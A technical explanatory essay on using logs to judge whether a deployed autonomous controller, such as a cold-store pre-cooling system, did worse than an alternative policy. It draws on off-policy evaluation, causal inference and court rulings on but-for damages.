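# Judging from logs alone whether a deployed autonomous controller did worse than an alternative policy

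## The question, the basic concepts and a worked case

An autonomous controller is a system that takes in measurements, chooses an action and carries it out without waiting for a person's approval. Such controllers run cooling plants and choose what a streaming service shows on its home page. After a controller has run for a while, its owner, a regulator or someone who lost money may claim that another way of choosing actions would have done better. Often the only evidence is the log, which records the controller's inputs, its actions and what followed. How far the log can support the claim is partly a statistical question and partly a legal one.

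An experiment would answer the question more directly than logs can. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one run by engineers at DeepMind, Google and the building-systems firm Trane. At each of two sites, a learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling plant on alternate days for three months. The engineers discarded data from the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and load. The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Someone judging a controller's past conduct usually has no such experiment to use and can't run one after the fact.

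### Controllers, policies, logs and values

A controller's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Holding the Cold* (Chen, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of industrial refrigeration, defines a policy as a map from the state of the system to a command for the compressors. Some policies are deterministic and always give the same action in the same situation, while others assign each available action a probability and draw one accordingly. The action probability, or propensity, is the probability with which the controller chose the logged action, given all its inputs.

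The deployed policy is the one that chose the logged actions. The literature also calls it the behaviour policy or logging policy. The alternative policy is the rule that someone compares it with, and it did not run in the logged period. The literature calls this the target policy or evaluation policy.

Each entry in a log records a situation, an action and an outcome. In the system that Luo and colleagues built, the situation was a set of 50 sensor readings taken every five minutes, the action was a set of 12 commands to the plant, and the outcome was the energy the plant used in the next five minutes. An outcome can also build up over many decisions that affect one another, and the horizon is the number of those decisions over which an analyst measures it.

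The value of a policy is the average outcome it would produce if it ran in the same conditions. For decisions that stand alone, with a horizon of one, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give a definition that comes to this when written out:

V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) μ(x, a)

Here p(x) is how often situation x occurs, π(a | x) is the probability that policy π picks action a in that situation, and μ(x, a) is the average outcome of taking that action there. If the outcome measures something undesirable, lower values are better.

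The average of the logged outcomes estimates the deployed policy's value, so the terms of the formula don't need to be estimated separately. For the alternative policy, π is available if someone wrote the rule down, and p(x) can be estimated from the log as long as the choice of policy doesn't change which situations arise. The difficulty is in estimating μ(x, a), because the log has information about it only where the controller took action a in situation x.

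Better record-keeping would not close this gap, because if a warehouse did not pre-cool on Tuesday, no sensor could have measured what Tuesday would have cost with pre-cooling. Nobody can observe the same unit both with a treatment and without it, which the statistician Paul Holland named the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). He describes two ways around it. One is to assume that units are alike or stable enough to stand in for each other, as when someone flicks a light switch on and off and concludes that the switch works the light. The other is to estimate an average effect over many units instead of the effect on one, using some units to learn about the treatment and others to learn about its absence. Both depend on assumptions that nobody can test from the data. Holland also insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another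 cause, so the claim that a controller did badly is incomplete unless it specifies what the controller did worse than.

### Three different claims

People who say that a controller did worse may mean that it was worse on average, that it caused a certain total loss over some period, or that it caused one particular incident. Evidence for any one of these can be weak evidence for the other two.

A French drug case involved all three kinds of claim. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, discuss benfluorex, a diabetes drug that was sold for many years and that many people took to lose weight. A study of more than a million diabetic patients found that those taking it were hospitalized with heart valve disease about three times as often as the others, which is a claim about averages. In 2010 the French health agency extrapolated from this study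 and a smaller one to attribute about 500 deaths over thirty years to the drug, which is a claim about a total. Dawid and colleagues then imagine a woman with valve disease who sues the manufacturer. Her expert can testify that the drug causes such disease in general, but the court has to decide what caused hers, and even perfect statistics on the general question would be only indirect evidence for that.

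Multiplying the average daily difference between two policies by the number of days gives the total difference over those days, but it may not give the right total for a different set of days. Suppose a warehouse's old rule beats the new controller in hot weather and matches it otherwise. Over a typical year the controller does worse on average, but an owner who sues over a cool spring may have lost nothing.

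Judging a single incident is harder than estimating an average. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, gives an example in which 20 members of the family of Zeus each have one outcome with a heart transplant and one without. Ten would die if everyone had the transplant and ten would die if nobody did, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant changes the outcome for 12 of the 20, killing six and saving six. Readers can see this only because the textbook lists both outcomes for each person. A real log would record only one, so a reader could not tell from it that the transplant had affected anyone.

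Courts draw this distinction. Dawid and Musio (2021) describe a US case in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* in which more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show that the drug can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it caused theirs (specific causation). The court found that they had not established general causation for the three lower doses. It was willing to consider general causation for the highest dose, but the plaintiffs in the two test cases failed to show specific causation, and Pfizer won.

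Dawid and Musio also distinguish questions of decision from questions of attribution, and disputes about controllers can involve either. An owner considering whether to go back to the old rule faces a decision and needs to know average outcomes. A customer whose goods spoiled last July is asking whether the controller was responsible, which is a question of attribution. The best available answer to that question is usually a probability of causation, the chance that the harm would not have occurred under the alternative, given that it did occur.

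### When a log can identify the alternative's value

An analyst can sometimes use the log to estimate at least the alternative policy's average outcome, or value. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) states three conditions under which the log determines this value, meaning that an analyst with enough records would arrive at the right number.

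**Consistency** requires that the logged outcome of an action be the outcome that the same action would have had under the alternative. Suppose that "pre-cool" in a warehouse's log covers both two-hour and six-hour runs of the compressors, while the old rule always called for six hours. The analyst then learns little about the old rule from the two-hour days. Hernán and Robins give the example of heart transplants, which are not one treatment if some surgeons are much better at them than others. Consistency also fails when one decision affects the outcome of another. Cold left over from Monday can lower Tuesday's bill, so Tuesday's cost depends on both days' actions, but the log pairs it only with Tuesday's. Douglas and colleagues consider the condition reasonable for a home page with a single recommendation slot, and doubtful for a feed where several items compete for attention.

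**Overlap** requires that the controller sometimes took every action that the alternative would take in the same situation. If doctors give a transplant to every patient in critical condition, their records cannot show how such patients fare without one. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem with data from Trane's old controller, a fixed, deterministic program, because many of its settings never changed. Models trained on that data often predicted energy use from the state of the plant alone, ignoring the actions. They still predicted well, so a good fit to a log does not prove that the log can be used to evaluate other actions. The log does not need to include actions that the alternative would never take.

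**No hidden confounder.** A hidden confounder is an unlogged factor that influenced both the controller's action and the outcome. Hernán and Robins imagine a study that did not record smoking, in which doctors preferred to give heart transplants to nonsmokers. The transplant patients then do better partly because they smoke less. In a warehouse, the site manager might hear by phone that a truckload of warm produce is coming and order pre-cooling by hand. The produce raises the day's cost whatever the compressors do, so pre-cooling looks expensive in the log. The usual estimators cannot separate the action's effect from the confounder's, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they then give biased values.

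We can often check overlap by counting, but we can't check that there is no hidden confounder, because that would require the outcomes that treated cases would have had without treatment, which nobody has. Software has an advantage over doctors here. If the controller drew its actions at random, with known probabilities that depended only on logged inputs, then its design rules out hidden confounders, as Douglas and colleagues point out for such systems. This is no longer guaranteed if the log omits one of those inputs or a person overrides the controller.

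Researchers also commonly assume that there is no confounding. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by acting and receiving rewards, they usually start from a Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns against treating that assumption as proof that confounding is absent. Whether the recorded state contains everything relevant depends on the plant or hospital, not on the choice of model.

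### Two traditions, one question

Machine-learning researchers call this task off-policy evaluation (OPE), which means estimating the value of one policy from data that another policy generated. They developed it mainly to screen new policies before use in settings such as medicine, where trying a bad policy could hurt people. The same methods can also be used to assess past decisions. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), for example, replays a year of a data centre's records through a fitted model and estimates how much energy slightly different settings would have saved at each moment. Some of the later methods also rely on a model. Others use importance weights, which count each logged outcome more or less heavily depending on how likely the alternative policy was to choose that action, compared with the policy that generated the log. Statisticians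 have worked on nearly the same problem under other names, and Uehara and colleagues remark that the two communities often do not know each other's results.

According to *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023), the usual test in court is that an exposure caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened but for the exposure. In the US courts' reference manual on scientific evidence, *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* (Allen, Brain and Lacerda, 2025) extends this test to a whole imagined course of events, called the but-for world. It differs from the actual world only in the harmful act and its reasonably foreseeable economic consequences. Damages are the difference between the plaintiff's position in the but-for world and the plaintiff's actual position.

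If the alternative policy takes the place of the lawful conduct, the two questions are nearly the same. Both concern an outcome that nobody observed, with everything else held as it was. However, OPE can be used to estimate an average value for any alternative the analyst specifies, sensible or not. A court first has to decide which alternative the defendant owed the plaintiff, and then needs an amount for a particular plaintiff over a particular period.

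### A cold store and its log

The worked case is invented but realistic. It concerns refrigerated warehouses that pre-cool, which means chilling the rooms further than currently needed so that the stored goods hold the cold for later. According to Trellis' *Why this cold storage warehouse operator warmed up to artificial intelligence*, the warehouse company Lineage overcools its freezers at night or when power is cheap, to about five degrees below the safe limit, and then switches them off until they warm up again. Lineage is also a partner in a research project at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) that is developing learned controllers for such buildings. UCSB's *Modernizing the Cold Chain* reports potential savings of up to 22 percent of operating costs.

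Pre-cooling can also waste money. Chen and colleagues explain that compressors are most efficient at full capacity, which is a reason to run them hard and store the surplus. But a colder room draws in more heat from outside, so some of the stored cold is lost before it is used. Whether pre-cooling saves money depends on the building and the day.

In the invented case, a controller decides each day whether to pre-cool each warehouse. Before the controller was installed, the operator followed a fixed rule of pre-cooling on hot days and only on hot days. Simple rules like this can be strong alternatives. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) reports that a hand-tuned pre-cooling rule saved 12 percent in a simulated office over three hot weekdays. The operator now suspects that the old rule would have cost less than the controller. The log covers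 1,000 site-days, where a site-day is one warehouse on one day, and for now each counts as a separate decision.

| Weather | Controller's action | Site-days | Mean cost per site-day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hot | Pre-cooled | 60 | $100 |
| Hot | Did not pre-cool | 240 | $130 |
| Mild | Pre-cooled | 70 | $70 |
| Mild | Did not pre-cool | 630 | $60 |

Calculating the controller's own result takes only arithmetic. The four groups cost $6,000, $31,200, $4,900 and $37,800, for a total of $79,900, or $79.90 per site-day.

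Comparing all the days with pre-cooling to all the days without is misleading, because weather influenced both the action and the cost. The 130 pre-cooled days cost about $83.85 on average and the other 870 about $79.31, which makes pre-cooling look more expensive. But 46 percent of the pre-cooled days were hot, against 28 percent of the rest, and hot days are expensive with or without pre-cooling. Among hot days alone, the pre-cooled group was $30 cheaper. Weather is therefore a confounder, though not a hidden one, since the log records it.

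The controller pre-cooled on 60 of the 300 hot days and 70 of the 700 mild days. The fixed rule would have pre-cooled on every hot day and no mild days. Would the fixed rule have cost less than $79.90 per site-day?

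## Fixing the claim: which alternative, which outcome, which period

The operator could also compare the controller with policies cruder than the fixed rule, such as pre-cooling every day or never pre-cooling. If we take the log's group averages at face value, the mean costs per site-day are as follows.

| Policy | 300 hot site-days | 700 mild site-days | All 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | $124 | $61 | $79.90 |
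| Never pre-cool | $130 | $60 | $81.00 |
| Always pre-cool | $100 | $70 | $79.00 |

Over the whole log, the controller did better than never pre-cooling and worse than always pre-cooling. On mild days alone, the opposite was true. So anyone claiming that the controller "did worse" has to name the alternative, the outcome and the period.

Whether a decision lost money can depend on the alternative it is compared with, as a dispute over a pension fund shows. In October 1981 the trustees of the Grumman Corporation's pension plan, who were also senior officials of the company, used the plan's money to buy 1,158,000 Grumman shares to defeat a takeover bid. According to *Donovan v. Bierwirth* (1985), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, they paid an average of $38.34 a share. The bid failed, and within about a month the price had fallen to roughly $23. Seventeen months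 after the purchase the trustees sold at $47.55, for a gain of $13.2 million including dividends. Over the same period the plan's stock portfolio would have earned $4.7 million more than that, and its mixed portfolio of stock and cash $1.8 million more. The trustees argued that the money would otherwise have been in short-term cash holdings, which would have earned only about $7.1 million, or $6.1 million less than the shares did.

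### Candidates for the alternative

**The rule that ran before** is usually the easiest alternative to defend. The operator could have kept it, and if the complaint is that the operator should never have switched, it is probably what would have run otherwise. But beating a wasteful old rule doesn't show that a controller is any good. The written rule may also differ from what staff did. If the night shift skipped pre-cooling on one hot day in four, the policy that ran was "pre-cool on three hot days out of four", which has a different value from the written rule.

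**A competent human** is a natural comparator where a machine takes over a person's job. Section 2 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would otherwise be. This second comparator differs from the first because the traffic Britain would otherwise have includes many drivers who are not careful and competent, such as drunk or distracted ones.

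The choice of comparison driver affects what crash data can show. The UK Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo that found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. The department takes this as evidence that current vehicles outperform the average driver. It is harder to tell whether they match a careful and competent driver, because when the department asked for evidence, it received no clear definition of one. Most respondents listed behaviours, such as anticipating hazards. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact standard, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British principles were still a draft in September 2026, when the transport-technology body ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*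 (2026).

Even the Dutch standard, "drive like an examiner", is incomplete for log analysis. An analyst cannot tell which action to expect in each logged situation until someone turns the standard into a rule, as engineers have done for a few kinds of traffic conflict.

**A rival system** shows what the technology of the day could do, but its makers may have built it for a different purpose. Former Intel employees met this objection when they sued over the alleged underperformance of the company's retirement funds, which held hedge funds and private equity. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit in *Anderson v. Intel Corp. Inv. Policy Comm* (2025), finding the proposed comparison funds unsuitable. According to PLANADVISER's *Intel Urges SCOTUS to Use 'Apples-to-Apples' Benchmark in ERISA Case*, Intel says that it designed the funds to reduce risk after the 2008 financial crisis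 and that they beat more stock-heavy funds in down years. Whether the funds did worse therefore depends on whether they are judged on returns or on protection against a crash, and over which years. The same is true of a refrigeration controller that spends more on electricity to keep a larger reserve of cold in case a compressor fails.

The law on this point is unsettled. In the Intel case, Judge Berzon joined the majority but wrote separately that a complaint need not name a comparator. The justices agreed in January to consider whether such complaints must include a "meaningful benchmark", or an appropriate investment for comparison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine ERISA Pleading Standards* (2026). Law360's *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit* reported that several justices favoured requiring meaningful comparisons at the October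 argument. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026.

### Hindsight

**The best policy in hindsight** picks each day's action after seeing how the day would turn out. Suppose that pre-cooling and not pre-cooling cost the same on average, and that the two costs vary independently from day to day, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $20. No rule that must choose before the costs are known can then beat any other on average. But someone who saw both costs before choosing would pay about $11.30 a day less than the average, so even a perfect controller would seem to waste $11.30 a day. Machine-learning researchers compare systems with the best fixed choice in hindsight and call the gap "regret", but they use it to measure how fast a system learns, not whether anyone was at fault.

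A fair alternative may therefore use only information available when the controller had to act. US pension law has a similar rule for trustees. In a case about Genentech's retirement plan, the Ninth Circuit repeated that the law requires "prudence, not prescience" and judged the trustees by the circumstances at the time. The American Benefits Council made an argument from incentives in the Intel case, warning that giving past returns too much legal weight would press trustees to "buy high and sell low" by chasing top performers, according to PLANSPONSOR's *American Benefits Council Urges Supreme Court to Reject ERISA Claims Based Solely* on fund underperformance. The council was arguing for fewer lawsuits, but its point seems to apply to controllers too, because an operator who expects to be compared with last year's best policy has a reason to keep switching to it.

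An analyst can also give an alternative policy the benefit of hindsight by accident. Warehouses often pre-cool overnight, before anyone knows the next afternoon's temperature, so applying the old rule to measured afternoon temperatures gives it a perfect forecast. In the worked case, "hot" therefore means that the previous evening's forecast was hot. A rival's software can also benefit from hindsight if its makers trained the current version on data from the disputed period, so the comparison should use the version that existed at the time.

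"Available" can cover more than the controller used. If a free public forecast existed and the operator never connected it, an alternative that uses the forecast may be fair, because failing to connect it could be the alleged fault. The analyst would then need archived forecasts, as originally issued.

### Matching the alternative to the complaint

Several candidates usually pass this test, and no amount of data can settle which one to use. Allen and colleagues describe disagreement over the alternative scenario as generally a legal question. In their example, a court finds a copier company's long-term contracts unlawful because they shut out competitors. A competitor's expert calculates damages as if there had been no contracts. The company's expert assumes medium-term contracts, which the company says would have been lawful, and arrives at a much smaller sum, though both experts may have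 done the arithmetic correctly.

Dawid and colleagues also argue that the choice of alternative can be a matter of policy as much as of science. Public authorities sued tobacco companies for hiding the dangers of smoking and so raising the cost of health care. The companies could reply that smokers die earlier, so more smoking might have reduced the total cost. Courts have usually refused to hear this defence. They compare the actual world with one in which people smoke less and are healthier as a result, but live exactly as long as they did. No real policy could have produced that world, but courts adopt it because they will not credit a defendant with the savings from early deaths.

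A milder version of the problem could arise in a cold store. If a controller lets a room of produce spoil, the empty room costs less to cool for the next week. A literal comparison would count that saving in the controller's favour, and nobody can decide from the log alone whether it should.

Once a court has settled which conduct was wrongful, the alternative must differ from the actual controller only in that conduct. The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Comcast Corp. v. Behrend* (2013), who represented more than two million current and former cable subscribers around Philadelphia, failed on this point. They had four theories of how Comcast's dominance in the area had raised prices. The trial court accepted only one for the class action, that Comcast had deterred "overbuilders", firms that build a second cable network where one already exists. The plaintiffs' expert had compared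 Philadelphia prices with those in benchmark counties where Comcast had a smaller market share, and put the damages at $875.6 million. But the model estimated what prices would have been without any of the four distortions, so the total could include overcharges unrelated to overbuilders. The Court held, five to four, that such a model could not support the class action because it did not isolate the harm from deterring overbuilders.

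The dissenters thought the model still worked. Comcast itself had argued that the three rejected theories had no effect on prices, and if that was true, the whole overcharge came from deterred competitors. The dissenters also called the ruling "good for this day and case only". The ruling concerned whether a class action could go ahead, but the majority said damages models must match the theory of liability at trial too.

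Suppose the warehouse operator accuses the controller's supplier of using an out-of-date electricity tariff, misplacing a temperature sensor and ignoring forecasts, and only the tariff complaint is upheld. The right alternative is then the same controller with the correct tariff. Comparing the controller with the old fixed rule would mix the effect of the tariff error with the effects of the other alleged faults and every other difference between the two. The narrower alternative may be easier to specify, since the supplier can rerun the software on the logged inputs with the correct tariff and see what it would have chosen.

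### Should the most profitable alternative win?

In *Donovan*, the trial judge found no loss because the trustees had sold the shares for more than they paid. The Second Circuit reversed, comparing what the plan earned with what it would have earned if the money had been available for other plan purposes. If several alternative strategies were equally plausible, the trial court was to presume the most profitable one, and trustees who had breached their duty had to prove that the money would have earned less. The court cited a 1722 case in which a defendant who would not return a chimney sweep's jewel had to pay the value of the best jewels.

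The court was just as strict about the period. If the investment had been sold, the comparison ran to the date of sale. Otherwise the trial court would pick a reasonable date, so that trustees could not hold on to a bad investment until it recovered.

The court's presumption partly suits controllers, because an operator whose fault is already established, and who decided what the log would record, has a weak claim to the benefit of the doubt. But the court was calculating a loss, and for that purpose it assumed that the trustees had breached their duty. Using the same presumption to prove fault makes little sense, because some plausible policy would nearly always have done better.

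The pension plan's alternatives also had known returns, because market prices existed whether or not the plan bought. For a controller, there are only estimates of how the alternatives would have done. Choosing the best of several estimates partly selects for favorable error, and software with a few adjustable settings can supply thousands of candidates where the plan had three or four. The rule therefore seems usable for controllers only when someone has already established fault, the list of alternatives is limited to policies the operator had run or seriously planned to run, and the calculation allows for estimation error.

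Even for investments, the measure of loss has to fit the complaint. Groom Law Group's *Another federal court adopts more defense friendly position on damages* describes *Taylor v. KeyCorp*, in which employees alleged that the price of company stock was artificially inflated. The court refused to compare the stock with alternative investments and measured the loss as the price paid minus what the stock was worth.

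### Choosing the comparator after seeing the log

Suppose an expert compares the controller with 20 alternatives, all exactly as good as the controller. Each estimated difference has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of $4 per site-day, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The largest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the best-looking alternative will appear, on average, about $7.50 per site-day better than the controller.

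A significance test gives little protection if the expert applies it only to the winner. A one-sided 2.5 percent test passes any alternative that appears at least $7.84 better, and it would wrongly pass a single equal alternative one time in 40. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

Searching across five alternatives, four outcomes and six periods makes 120 comparisons, and if their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is about 95 percent. Estimates from the same log share records, so their errors are usually correlated and the true chance is lower, but it is still well above the 2.5 percent for a single comparison unless the comparisons are nearly identical. The choice of period can be biased even if nobody runs a search, because people tend to complain after a bad stretch. A defendant can search too, and the worst-looking of 20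 equal alternatives will make the controller appear $7.50 better.

The simplest remedy is to name the alternative, outcome and period beforehand. A regulator can do this when it approves the controller. In a lawsuit the log already exists, so the parties have to do it before anyone on either side has looked at the outcomes. They can still examine the logged situations and actions, which they need in order to check whether the log covers the alternative at all.

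If the search has already happened, the expert should disclose every comparison and correct for their number. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each must pass a test at 0.125 percent, which raises the estimated difference needed to pass from $7.84 to about $12.10. The correction is valid whether or not the errors are correlated, but it makes real differences harder to detect. An alternative that truly was $8 better would pass the uncorrected test about 52 percent of the time and the corrected test about 15 percent. The expert can instead choose the comparator on one part of the log and test it on another, but this makes the standard error larger.

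Before looking at the cost column, the cold-store operator could commit to the claim that the controller's mean cost over all 1,000 site-days was higher than the old rule's would have been with the same evening forecasts, stored goods and electricity prices.

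## Checking whether the log can answer the question

Once the operator has specified the claim about the old rule, an analyst can check whether the log is sufficient to test it. Most of this check doesn't require looking at the cost column.

### What happened and what would have happened

Logs are often excellent evidence of what happened. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran past the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police he had the self-driving software turned on. Within days Tesla's head of AI posted that, by the company's reading of the data, the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down and the car had reached 73 mph (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

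The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary findings in July. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data recovered from the car indicated that the driver had engaged the software and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100 percent. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The driver was therefore right that the software was on, but the software did not set the speed.

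The recovered data don't show whether the woman would have lived under a different policy. They don't show whether the software would have made the turn if the driver had left the pedal alone, or whether a car that refused full throttle on a residential street would have stopped in time. Engineers could try to answer these questions with simulations or track tests, but they would then be relying on more than the log. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published these findings.

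### Going through the log

The analyst should first check that the log contains the inputs as the controller received them. An operator may have later replaced old forecasts with better ones or corrected a faulty sensor's readings. The new values are more accurate, but the controller acted on the old ones.

The analyst next has to establish which actions were available. If a compressor was under repair on ten hot days, neither the controller nor the old rule could have pre-cooled on those days. The analyst then has to restate the alternative as pre-cooling on hot days when the plant is able to.

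The log should also show what the plant did, since the compressors may not start at midnight even if the controller commands pre-cooling then. Comparing commands with compressor run times will usually reveal any discrepancy. Each logged action should include the probability that the controller would choose it, though this is the entry most likely to be missing.

A software update partway through the log creates a second deployed policy. Suppose each version ran for half of the hot days, and the first pre-cooled on 40 percent of its hot days and the second on none. The pooled rate is 20 percent, but there is no overlap after the update. Pooling the two periods is safe only if nothing else that affects costs changed between them.

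The log needs a separate column for human overrides. If Tesla's data had shown only that the software was engaged, a reader might have blamed the software for the driver's acceleration. When a warehouse manager starts pre-cooling by hand, the log entry can look just like the controller's own decision, so a confounder may go unnoticed.

Outcomes can be hard to match to the decisions that caused them. If the log lists daily electricity costs but the bill is monthly, someone has divided the bill into days, and how they did so can create or hide a difference between policies. Spoiled goods may be discovered weeks after the decision that spoiled them.

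Finally, the analyst should compare the log with the calendar to find gaps. A power cut can stop the compressors and the logger together, so the missing days may be among the most expensive. The analyst can check that no cost entries are missing without looking at the amounts. A gap may count against an operator who had a legal duty to keep the record, but the cost of the missing days would still be unknown.

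### Recovering missing action probabilities

Many systems draw an action at random without calculating its probability. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) describe several ways to recover these probabilities. They study chatbots and recommendation systems, but the methods should also work for other controllers that choose partly at random.

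If the controller is a language model, the probabilities may be available directly. A language model generates tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Some services return the logarithm of each token's probability. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a command of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 had an overall probability of 0.36.

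This is the probability of one particular wording. "Start pre-cooling" and "begin pre-cooling" command the same action, so the action probability is the sum over all such wordings. A worse problem arises if the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The final command may be almost certain given that reasoning, but the model could have reasoned differently, so the action probability is an average over all the reasoning it might have written.

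In such cases the analyst can instead replay the controller by running the stored model many times on the logged inputs and counting how often it chooses each action. The model version, prompt and temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) must match those used at the time. Some systems also log options that they generated but did not use. These can serve as replays if they came from the same random process as the chosen action, but not if a fixed rule selected them as runners-up.

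Estimating probabilities by counting replays makes the importance weights too large on average. Suppose the true probability of pre-cooling on a hot day is 0.2, so the correct weight is 5. The controller might pre-cool in 15 of one set of 100 replays and in 25 of another. The estimated probabilities average 0.2, but the corresponding weights, 6.67 and 4, average 5.33. Athey and colleagues put the relative excess at about (1 − P)/(MP) for a true probability P and M replays, which comes to 4 percent here. Adding more records to the log does not remove this excess.

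Their remedy is to keep replaying until the logged action has come up a set number of times, r. If this takes T replays, T/r is an unbiased estimate of 1/P, where P is the probability that a replay produces the logged action. With r = 10 and P = 0.2, the analyst would need 50 replays on average.

The analyst can also test whether the replayed controller is the one that ran. On days when 20 percent of the replays pre-cool, the real controller should have pre-cooled about 20 percent of the time. Over 300 such days, it should have pre-cooled on about 60, give or take 7. If the log shows 90, that is strong evidence that the replay used the wrong version, settings or inputs. The test is stricter for a deterministic controller, because every replay should reproduce the logged action.

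All of this requires someone to still have the model. Athey and colleagues note that, as of 2026, providers usually keep older language models available but have withdrawn some. Recommendation systems may change too often for later replays to be valid.

### Estimating them from the log

Without a stored model, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities from the log by working out how often the controller took each action in similar situations. In the running case, the controller pre-cooled on 60 of 300 hot days, so the estimated probability of pre-cooling on a hot day is 0.2. Estimation is less likely than replay to reveal that the log omits one of the controller's inputs. If an input is missing, the stored software may not run or may not reproduce the logged actions, but a statistical model can still be fitted to the remaining columns.

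Errors matter most when the probabilities are small. Estimating 0.51 instead of 0.50 changes a weight from 2 to 1.96, but estimating 0.01 instead of 0.02 changes it from 50 to 100. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that badly calibrated models, whose probabilities do not match the true frequencies, could make evaluations highly inaccurate even in a simple navigation task. On medical data, looking up the most similar past cases gave better-calibrated probabilities and better evaluations than the parametric models tried.

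Errors in the estimated probabilities compound over long horizons because the probabilities of linked decisions multiply. If each estimated probability is 5 percent too low, the weight on a sequence of 30 decisions is about 4.7 times too large. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves that a small relative error at each step can cause a bias that grows exponentially with the horizon.

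Estimated probabilities can work better than the true ones. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the probabilities from the same data used for the evaluation often reduced the total error. Suppose the true probability of pre-cooling on a hot day is 0.2, but by chance the controller pre-cooled on 70 of the 300 hot days instead of 60. With the true weight of 5, those 70 days count as 350 hot days, 50 more than there were. The estimated probability is 70/300, so the estimated weight is 300/70, or about 4.29, and the 70 days count as exactly 300.

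Estimating the action probabilities from several past steps can help, even when the controller used only the present one. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*. Fitting extra history corrects for more of the chance variation in which actions the controller drew, so with enough data a longer history lowers the variance of ordinary importance sampling or leaves it unchanged. However, it introduces bias in small samples. Their bound on this error grows in proportion to the length of the history and exponentially with the horizon.

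Zhou and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole. In large samples, longer histories generally reduced the error of two estimators but consistently increased the error of a third, which weights records by how often each policy would reach a given situation. Using estimated probabilities also generally produced more bias than using the true ones. For a log like the cold store's, this bias is probably the bigger concern. If costs depended on 30 linked days at a time, 1,000 site-days would contain only 33 separate sequences.

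### Overlap and effective sample size

With the action probabilities in hand, the analyst can compare the two policies.

| Weather and action | Site-days | Controller's probability | Old rule's probability | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hot, pre-cooled | 60 | 0.20 | 1 | 5 |
| Hot, not pre-cooled | 240 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild, pre-cooled | 70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild, not pre-cooled | 630 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.11 |

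The controller took both of the actions that the old rule would have taken, so there is overlap. But 310 of the 1,000 records have a weight of zero, and each pre-cooled hot day has to stand in for five. The effective sample size measures how much information this costs:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the number of records when all the weights are equal, and it falls close to 1 when a single weight dominates. Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,278, so the 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 439 (1,000² / 2,278). Whether that is enough depends on how large the disputed difference is compared with the ordinary variation in daily costs.

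An effective sample size computed over the whole log can be large even when the log has little relevant data for some conditions. Here it is 630 for the 700 mild days but only 60 for the 300 hot days, when the two policies differ most.

The result also depends on which inputs the analyst accounts for. Suppose the controller also received the price of overnight electricity, and that it pre-cooled on 57 of the 150 hot days with cheap power but only 3 of the 150 with expensive power. Price affects cost as well as the controller's choice, so the analyst can't ignore it. The weights on the pre-cooled hot days become 2.63 when power was cheap and 50 when it was expensive, and the effective sample size falls from 439 to about 115. The three records weighted 50 now make up 15 percent of the total weight, and a faulty meter on one of those days could change the finding.

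An analyst could exclude the 150 hot days with expensive power. Athey and colleagues recommend trimming records whose action probabilities are close to 0 or 1, but note that this changes the population the estimate describes. The finding would then cover only 850 of the 1,000 site-days in the operator's claim.

### When the controller never varied

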